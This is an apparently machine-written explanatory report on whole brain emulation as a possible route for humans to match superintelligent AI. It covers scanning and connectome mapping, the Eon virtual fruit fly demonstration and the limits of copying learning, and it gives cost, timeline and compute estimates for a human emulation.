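# Whole brain emulation as a route to human parity with superintelligence

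## What whole brain emulation is and why it is proposed as a way to match AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan that person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model, which should then think and act as the person would. The process is popularly called uploading, and a person who exists as a running emulation is called an emulated person, or upload. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. Software can run faster on better machines, exist in many copies and use more computing power as it becomes available. An emulated mind might share these advantages, so some writers regard emulation as the most scalable way for people to keep up with AI that would otherwise leave them far behind.

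### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes three steps: scan a brain automatically, decode its neural circuits, and use them to generate a program that corresponds one-to-one with the real brain's functions. The program also needs a virtual or physical body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section under a microscope and use software to trace the neurons from one section to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Modellers then give each neuron equations for how it responds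 to incoming signals, and give each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, a strength and perhaps a rule for how that strength changes with use. Running the emulation means repeatedly computing every neuron's next state from its present state and its inputs. According to the report, researchers must also record living brains at work. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it leaves open much about how they behave, including how often they fire and in what pattern.

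Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap whose definitions later researchers adopted, that emulating a brain would not require understanding it as a whole. It would require a complete database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but no insight into how those parts produce intelligence or consciousness. This makes emulation look like a shortcut, since it replaces a theory of the mind with a very large amount of measurement. It is less helpful if the aim is to exceed human ability, because someone who copied a mind without understanding it would not necessarily know how to improve it.

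The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where a program can mimic another machine by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. They describe a brain whose state at time t is x(t) and changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is its inputs and f its dynamics. Its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with dynamics F, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same behaviour within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

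Taken strictly, this definition probably rules out emulating a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two histories diverge, and no scan will be perfectly accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test. Brains are noisy, and if the model's errors are smaller than the noise, the emulation's history is practically indistinguishable from one the original brain might have had. For example, a successful emulation of a woman deciding whether to take a job has to decide in a way she might have, even if she would have decided differently that day.

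A chatbot trained on someone's writing fails this test however well it imitates the writer. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would either have the memory, stored in the connections between its neurons, or report that it had none.

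A generic brain simulation also falls short, because its wiring is not copied from any individual's brain. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain on large computing clusters, using simplified neurons. Such a model may have as many parts as a brain, but it could not be expected to resemble anyone in particular. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a model that reproduces one particular mind, which is what "emulation" means in the rest of this report.

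Even a model that qualifies as an emulation may be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity to learn, and they call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter. The measure that matters most here is fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the original person's thought, memory and character over time. An emulation that answered correctly for a minute and then gradually became somebody else would have low fidelity and be of little use to a person who hoped to go on living and working as software.

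### What it would mean to match a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to it. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with other animals, such as a chimpanzee, which could not write a contract even if given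 a thousand years.

These forms correspond to things one might do to an emulated person. Running the emulation faster is meant to produce speed superintelligence, copying it is meant to produce the collective form, and enlarging or redesigning it is meant to produce the quality form. The gains are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

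Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they are immediately good at different tasks. If he is right, an emulated person who had gained only speed might use the extra time to work out how to become cleverer. This is a point in favour of emulation, but the process would take time, and an AI that already had all three advantages would keep advancing in the meantime.

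"Matching" a superintelligence can mean either capability parity or parity of power. Capability parity is being able to do the thinking that a superintelligence does, or at least to follow and check it. The weaker standard matters because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof that she would never have discovered. Parity of power is being able to refuse, bargain with or leave a superintelligence without depending on its consent.

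In ordinary life, the more capable person often doesn't have more power. A tenant may understand lease law better than her landlord does and still have to move out when the lease ends, and a shareholder with a veto may be able to stop a factory without understanding any of the engineering. Most writing about keeping up with AI is about capability, but readers can easily mistake its conclusions for conclusions about power.

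### Why Chalmers wants humans to be peers

In a 2010 essay, partly republished as *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what place humans could have in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. He described four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Extinction is plainly undesirable. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in its own virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans share a world with machines that are superior to them. Chalmers objects that this may be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly operate enormously faster than people, and that it threatens to diminish the significance of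 human lives. He grants that it would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer.

That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They could do it by enhancing their brains, or by emulating them and enhancing the emulations. Chalmers thinks that in the long run only a departure from biology will serve: to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, people "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." He does not calculate how large the gap is. Bostrom's comparison of hardware gives some idea of why one might expect it to be large. Digital components switch about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. (These are ratios between components,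 and they do not show that an emulated person would think ten million times faster.)

Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind to a computer. In destructive uploading, someone freezes the brain, analyses it layer by layer and loads the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to do what each one does and then replace it, until nothing biological remains. Nondestructive uploading would require a scanner that could record individual neurons and synapses in a living brain, and he saw no prospect of one in the near future.

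Of the two arguments for being peers with machines, the one about speed is stronger. If machines can settle a matter in the time a human takes to read the agenda, human participation in the decision is a formality, whatever anyone intends. The argument about significance is a value judgement, and someone content with a long and pleasant life under benevolent machines need not share it. Neither argument is mainly about who could coerce whom. Chalmers also allows that AI might arrive first by some other route and only then help people become superintelligent, perhaps because its designers had made it value human enhancement. Humans would then initially depend on the AI for parity.

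Other writers want emulations for reasons that have less to do with parity. Chalmers observes that minds derived from humans would probably keep human values, which are imperfect but familiar. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, considers two strategic hopes. One is that copies of trusted people could do a great deal of careful work during a critical period, and the other is that a faithful emulation could grow step by step into a superintelligence with human loyalties. The memo rejects both, largely because of cost and timing, but it covers only the initial transition to advanced AI and expressly leaves aside what emulations might be good for later. The case for parity is partly about that later period, so rejecting these two proposals does not refute it.

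### Why implants and genetic enhancement would scale less

Emulation is an extreme measure, and it would be unnecessary if people could keep up with AI without giving up their brains. Jed McCaleb proposed something like this in *We have to Upgrade* (March 2023). His premises are that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) seems inevitable and that humans as they are now would lose control soon after it arrived. Upgrading humans seemed to him the only route to a good future.

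Two days later, the researcher Carl Shulman replied in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) that the available upgrades would not be enough. He accepts that human enhancement could help if it were widespread before AGI, but expects that people will probably not get much out of it by then. After AGI, he writes, the available enhancements would not let anyone keep up for more than a few weeks or months. AI research would keep improving the AI half of any human-machine combination while the brain stayed much the same, so a cyborg would soon be an AI system with a person attached. Any benefit from implants would have to come early, by helping people make better decisions about the first advanced systems.

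Shulman also objects to each technology individually. Brain-computer implants increase the bandwidth between a brain and a computer, but he thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought. He also does not expect implants to make adults much more intelligent, because much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which is over by adulthood. Finally, he considers the method dangerous, because people should not give an AI they do not trust read and write access to their brains.

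Genetic changes would take decades to have an effect because the children have to grow up, and the gains are also limited. Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the better of two embryos might gain about 4 IQ points, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24. Repeating the selection over many generations would add much more, and laboratory methods might shorten the cycle, but the resulting brains would still run at the speed of biological neurons.

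Commenting on *We have to upgrade*, Shulman wrote that emulation "can go further than the others," because people could gradually enhance emulations into enormous superintelligent minds of human origin, or at least speed them up and copy them by adding hardware. More or better computers could in principle benefit the whole of an emulated mind, whereas a person with an implant or an altered genome would still be limited by the speed of a biological brain.

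He did not think this made emulation likely to arrive before AGI. He expected advanced AGI to be able to develop emulation quickly, and thought emulation was a promising project to attempt with early AGI. He also warned that understanding parts of the brain could let engineers build AI inspired by neuroscience before anyone could emulate a specific person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the same warning to argue against the research: a completed emulation might raise its own intelligence and protect humanity, but a project that got only part of the way would mostly have helped AI developers.

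Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research, take a harder line and argue that we can't enhance humans to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T. They say a cyborg horse could in principle keep pace with the fastest racing car, but nobody would manage to build one before racing cars, or at around the same time, even if work on the horse began up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

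Much of the page concerns the limits of implants. Screens already deliver information to the brain at a good rate, in a form the visual cortex handles well. To do better, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain encodes any of these. Even a person who could download experience and run ten computers by thought would face an AI that did the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. Yudkowsky and Soares call the whole effort to keep up with AI "doomed", though they favour enhancing humans in the hope that smarter people might find a way out of the danger.

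Their page discusses implants and augmentation but not emulation, so it isn't a verdict on emulation, though some of its reasons carry over. The difficulty of loading knowledge into living tissue does not, because an emulator could in principle copy a mind's contents without being able to read them. The point about timing applies fully, since emulation that arrives after superintelligence would be too late, whatever it runs on. The point about relative speed also applies, because the computers that would run an emulated person faster would run an AI faster too.

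### The argument in four premises

No one of these writers sets out the whole case for emulation as a route to parity, but it can be assembled from what they say:

1. A computer can emulate a particular person faithfully.
2. People can speed up, copy and enlarge emulations.
3. Emulated people, scaled in this way, match AI.
4. Matching AI in capability ends human dependence on it.

Premise 1 is a scientific claim that is far from established. It also requires that the emulation can still learn and form memories, since a person who had lost those abilities would be unlikely to keep up with AI.

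Premise 2 claims that an emulation can be copied, sped up and enlarged, but these claims are not equally certain. An emulation is data, so once one exists, copying it takes almost no effort. Its speed depends on the hardware and on how well the computation divides among many chips. Enlargement is the least certain because it requires an understanding of the brain that, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, is not needed to emulate one. Yet enlargement is the change meant to produce quality superintelligence.

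The next step, premise 3, compares emulated people with AI. An emulated person could be vastly more capable than any human who has ever lived and still fall behind if AI gained more from the same hardware. Chalmers and Shulman give good reasons to think that a mind in software can go further than a biological one, but this doesn't show that it can keep up with AI. A more modest version of the premise requires only that emulated people be able to follow and check what an AI does, and it may hold even if the ambitious version fails.

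Premises 1 to 3 lead at most to parity of capability. Premise 4 moves from there to parity of power, and nothing in the earlier premises supports that step. An emulated person has to run on a machine, and the host (whoever builds, owns or administers that machine) may be the superintelligence the person hoped to stop depending on. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and conclude only that emulated people would understand their situation very well. That understanding would still be worth having, since people who can follow an argument are harder to deceive.

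The argument also assumes that an emulation is conscious and that it is the same person whose brain was scanned. Chalmers defends the first assumption as a functionalist, someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would have to vanish when a single tiny part was replaced, or fade gradually while the person went on believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. Biological theorists disagree. They think only biological systems can be conscious, so an upload would behave like the person without having any experiences. Chalmers is less sure about identity. A perfect twin would share his organisation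 without being him, so preserving a brain's organisation does not by itself guarantee that the person survives. He leans towards thinking that a person could survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing it.

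## How close science is to emulating a human brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by hundreds of trillions of synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest complete map of a nervous system so far, which covers about 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly. A human map would need about half a million times as many. Even for the fly, nobody has turned a map into a model that can do everything the living animal did.

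When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, emulation was largely theoretical, and the only animal with a complete connectome was *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose 2025 report is the most thorough assessment since then, describe large advances in mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity and running models of it. But the advances are uneven, and an emulation needs data on both wiring and activity. Mapping could probably reach the scale of a human brain with enough money and automation, whereas recording every neuron in a large living brain seems to run into physical limits.

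### Preserving, imaging and tracing the tissue

The first step is to preserve the brain without destroying the information in it. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue chemically and then cools it for storage. This stops all electrical activity, which would make emulation hopeless if memories existed only as continuing signals, but long-term memories seem to be more durable. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, without much effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memories are more fragile, so an emulated person might not remember the last few minutes before the procedure.

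It is less clear whether the preserved structure contains enough information. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain preserved in this way, under ideal conditions, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. About 70% of respondents agreed that memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, yet a majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual molecules. Fewer than one in eight of those invited took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, neuroscientists clearly disagree about what a scan would have to capture.

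Next, technicians slice the brain and image it. To distinguish the finest branches of neighbouring neurons, they should use a resolution of about 10 nanometres per image point. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, images of a fly brain at this resolution would take up about 80 terabytes, and images of a mouse brain about an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. A human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression methods shrink such files by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

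Electron microscopes can resolve this level of detail, but they are slow and produce only greyscale images. Expansion microscopy is a promising alternative. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells the tissue to perhaps twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes, which cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, can then make out individual synapses. Researchers can also stain the expanded tissue with dyes that mark particular proteins, which is useful because two synapses that look the same under an electron microscope may have different receptors and so behave differently.

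Software then traces each neuron through millions of images. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. The male fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, even if human neurons were as simple as a fly's.

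A human connectome is therefore impossible without almost complete automation. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for imaging it. Since then, Google Research has released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has developed protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours, making them easier to follow from one image to the next. Schons now thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

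The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to map its connections is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

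### Recording activity and fitting the model

Since a connectome leaves much about its neurons' behaviour unknown, modellers also need recordings from living brains. Schons calculates that recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements per second. The best optical methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse roughly 20 times a second, which is nearly a million times fewer measurements per second.

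Better cameras alone will not close this gap. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light does not penetrate far enough to show individual neurons deep in a large brain. The fastest-growing method, calcium imaging, makes neurons glow when they are active, but it is usually too slow to separate one electrical pulse, or spike, from the next. No experiment has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once with every spike visible, even in the worm. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it is free to crawl.

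Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording neural activity in small animals, mapping the same animals' brains, working out how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and using those rules to infer how neurons behave in larger brains. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia Research Campus and Google has begun to do this with larval zebrafish, recording about 70,000 neurons in one fish before imaging its brain. Januszewski and Jain (2026) say in *A connectomics milestone* that a preliminary version of a combined dataset is now public. Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Human emulation more or less depends on such inference, because nobody has a realistic plan for recording 86 billion neurons individually.

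The history of attempts to emulate the worm shows that data, rather than hardware, is the main bottleneck. A single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. The worm's connectome dates from 1986. Forty years later, models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but none emulates it faithfully.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran far slower than real time, but faster computers would not have solved the more basic problem, which was that the researchers had no human connectome. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to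 a tenth of the real number.

### The fruit fly that was not uploaded

The fruit fly is the best test of how much a connectome can do. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model covering most of those neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the charge crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection between two neurons is

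strength = W × s × n

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single number used for the whole brain.

W was the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron in the fly's feeding system fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated neurons in real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for such a crude model and good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons were also silent unless stimulated, unlike those in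 a living brain.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating, beside an animation of its brain activity. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% figure matches the result from Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, so it doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

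Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, was much more careful. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model calculates its response, and the program reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The program translates this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", using rules the team chose partly by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The visual activity shown in the video had little effect on what the virtual fly did.

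This was useful engineering. It showed that a connectome-based model can select actions for a body in a continuous loop, but not that anyone had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body could already walk and groom, so replacing the brain model with a short list of rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The demonstration also left out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn commands from a real fly's brain into coordinated steps.

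In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point with an experiment. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to convert the worm's motor activity into movements of the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked realistically, even though the pairing makes no biological sense. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired brain would have worked equally well.

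Eon's fly is slightly less arbitrary, because the team used descending neurons that biologists had linked to the relevant actions, so the fly's connectome may still have contributed something. But the worm experiment does show that lifelike movement is very weak evidence of a faithful brain model. Carboncopies argues that a proper test would have to check whether the model's internal circuits reproduce known patterns of activity.

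People close to Eon had doubts too. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex (*So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*). Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

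The newer male map includes the brain and nerve cord of a single animal, joined by an intact neck, so modellers can trace a signal from the eyes to the legs instead of inventing the link between them. Januszewski and Jain report that it contains 125 million synaptic connections. But it is still a wiring diagram of a dead fly, and a convincing upload would have to preserve something that particular fly had learned. Researchers could test this by training a fly to avoid a smell, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation avoids the same smell, but nobody has done this for any animal.

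### Why learning is the hardest part to copy

Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Its synapses have fixed strengths, as they do in most large brain models. In a living brain, connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience. These changes, called plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers. No existing model has everything Schons considers necessary for an emulation: plasticity, accurate wiring, accurate activity, hormones and similar signals, and some cells other than neurons.

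A human emulation without plasticity might remember its childhood and hold a short conversation. But like a patient with severe amnesia, it could not remember yesterday's work, let alone learn enough to follow a superintelligence's reasoning.

Plasticity, the way synapses change in strength, is harder to copy than wiring because a scan captures only one moment. It may show that a synapse is strong, but not what would make it weaker. To find that out, researchers have to watch living synapses change, but most recordings last minutes or hours. One of the longest in flies is made up of 30-second samples taken over a week, about 15 hours in total.

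Some of the relevant processes are also slow. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the example of an animal that learns to avoid a food because it became ill hours after eating it. New tastes trigger two chemical processes in certain neurons. Both begin within half an hour, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would find these neurons' responses baffling. Some receptors also start chains of reactions that can alter which genes a neuron uses or the rules by which its synapses change.

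Small molecular errors in an emulation could have large effects. Alcohol and psychiatric drugs can change someone's mood and judgement by acting on a few kinds of molecule, without rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong receptors might behave like someone permanently on a drug. If its learning rules were wrong, the errors could also accumulate, because each day's faulty learning would alter the brain that started the next day.

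The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, that the human connectome is too complex ever to be fully simulated, since its synapses are always changing. This seems too strong, because computers can simulate changing systems when programmers know the rules of change, and researchers have begun to find some of those rules. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined a connectome of part of an elephantnose fish's brain with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensations. But the study covered only one circuit, and a person's memory and character involve many.

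### Whether copying is enough without understanding

The economist Robin Hanson defends Sandberg and Bostrom's view that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole in his book *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length. Hanson argues that because brains evolved to process signals reliably, the features of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in it. Otherwise, irrelevant changes would constantly disrupt thought. Artificial ears and eyes work because engineers could separate the signals from the rest of the biology. If scientists can do the same for each type of brain cell, they can emulate a brain cell by cell, because its signal processing is just the sum of what its cells do.

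Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that the first step is to get a human connectome, but he doubts that measuring the cells and assembling the pieces would then produce a working mind. He gives the example of a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts when a mother suckles her young. Their behaviour is easy to describe, but reproducing it from the properties of individual cells took researchers about twenty years, partly because the cells communicate through chemicals released from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. He also cites a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach, which scientists still can't completely explain after decades of study with a full wiring diagram.

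His main argument is that a team can better fix a failing model if it knows what the circuit is for. Such a team can work out whether a missing molecule matters and perhaps find a simpler substitute. A team that has only copied the parts will see that the emulation is behaving oddly but have little idea why, and may not even know whether its scan measured the right things.

The evidence from small animals partly supports both sides. Shiu's model, with one fitted number, did better than one might expect from Byrnes's examples, but it did so on circuits whose functions researchers already understood, so they knew which results to look for. Byrnes regards the failure to reproduce all the worm's behaviour as evidence for his view, while Schons blames the lack of recordings from a moving worm. Both explanations could be true. Byrnes makes a good case that debugging a copied brain would be very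 slow, but he does not show that better measurements could never make copying work.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests avoiding the problem by recording a lot of an animal's behaviour and training an artificial network to reproduce it. This might create a useful imitation, but for a person it has the same weakness as the chatbot trained on a diary.

If Byrnes is right, emulation will take longer, but the people who achieve it will know much more about how minds work, and so have a better chance of improving one.

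### Cost and dates

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimates. The table's connectome figures assume that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. Its figures for mouse and human emulations assume that researchers first emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. The last column gives the median dates from the neuroscientists' survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Cost of a connectome (Schons) | First convincing emulation (Schons) | Emulation date (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues) |
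|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | low hundreds of thousands of dollars | about $100 million, in 3–8 years | no figure |
| Mouse | about 70 million | low hundreds of millions for the first | about $1 billion, in the 2030s | around 2065 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about $100 billion for the first | tens of billions, by the late 2040s | around 2125 |

Schons calls his mouse and human figures optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His simple extrapolation puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost. His estimate for the emulation makes sense only if mapping becomes much cheaper than it would be with today's equipment.

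The survey's dates may be later partly because respondents answered in 2024, before some of the recent advances in tracing. Eon is far more optimistic than either source and, according to Wright, hopes to simulate a mouse's entire connectome within two years. That would first require a map of a mouse brain, which researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect to take another 10 to 15 years.

All these dates could change if AI takes over much of the research. Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because scientists still have to prepare tissue, operate microscopes and experiment on living animals. It is reasonable to expect delays from this work, but hard to know how long they would last if AI could also design the experiments and run the laboratories.

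Even the late 2040s estimate is for an emulation that would not let a particular person keep up with AI. Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. The first human emulation might work like a human brain without having any particular person's memories. He considers transferring a whole identity a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

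## How fast an emulated person could think

Speedup is subjective time divided by clock time. An emulated person lives five days in one at a speedup of 5, while a day of thought takes more than three months at a speedup of 1/100. When Andregg announced Eon's virtual fly, he wrote that an upload could outpace real time and keep up with AI, because "transistors are a billion times faster than neurons". An emulation running a billion times faster than real time would live through a century in about three seconds. The most detailed recent estimate for a human emulation on present-day chips is a speedup of about 5.

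### Why fast transistors do not make a fast brain

Neurons are slower than transistors, but the brain's 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses all operate at once. A chip has far fewer circuits, so each circuit must simulate many neurons in turn, which uses up most of the transistor's speed advantage. If 20,000 chips shared the work of emulating one human brain, each would simulate 4.3 million neurons and 8.5 billion synapses. A moderately detailed model also needs about 345 arithmetic operations to advance one neuron by a tenth of a millisecond, and each operation involves a great many transistors.

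Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Before a processor can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's state from memory, and when a neuron fires, the signal may have to travel to thousands of neurons on other chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. At 1.4-fold every two years, a tenfold improvement takes almost 14 years. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute (2023), Andregg divided the requirements of a human emulation into memory, interconnects and processors, and described connectivity as a significant challenge.

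### How much hardware one emulation needs

The fullest worked estimate is in the sceptical 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition. It starts from one of Zanichelli and colleagues' reference models, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The computer updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is

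neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10^17
synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19
total ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, so by simple division the model needs about 209,000 chips. The H100 can be about fifteen times faster on the large matrix multiplications common in AI. Zanichelli and colleagues used this kind of peak figure when they judged that a human emulation was within reach of xAI's Colossus, a cluster that then had 100,000 H100s. But a brain model consists of scattered, irregular calculations that the matrix circuits cannot speed up, so 100,000 H100s supply only about half the computation it needs.

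Even 209,000 chips would be too few if the program updates every synapse at every step. It would have to read about 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) from memory each second, and an H100 can move about 3 terabytes per second. That would take nine million chips, or 900,000 if arranging the data cleverly cut the traffic tenfold.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, using one formula to calculate how far its state has decayed since the last one. At one spike per second, this takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the memo estimates a smaller gain for the whole simulation, between 10-fold and 50-fold. The memo also assumes 16-bit numbers instead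 of 32-bit ones, which doubles the rate of arithmetic. Even with the work doubled to allow for long-term learning, fewer than 10,000 H100s could then do the arithmetic.

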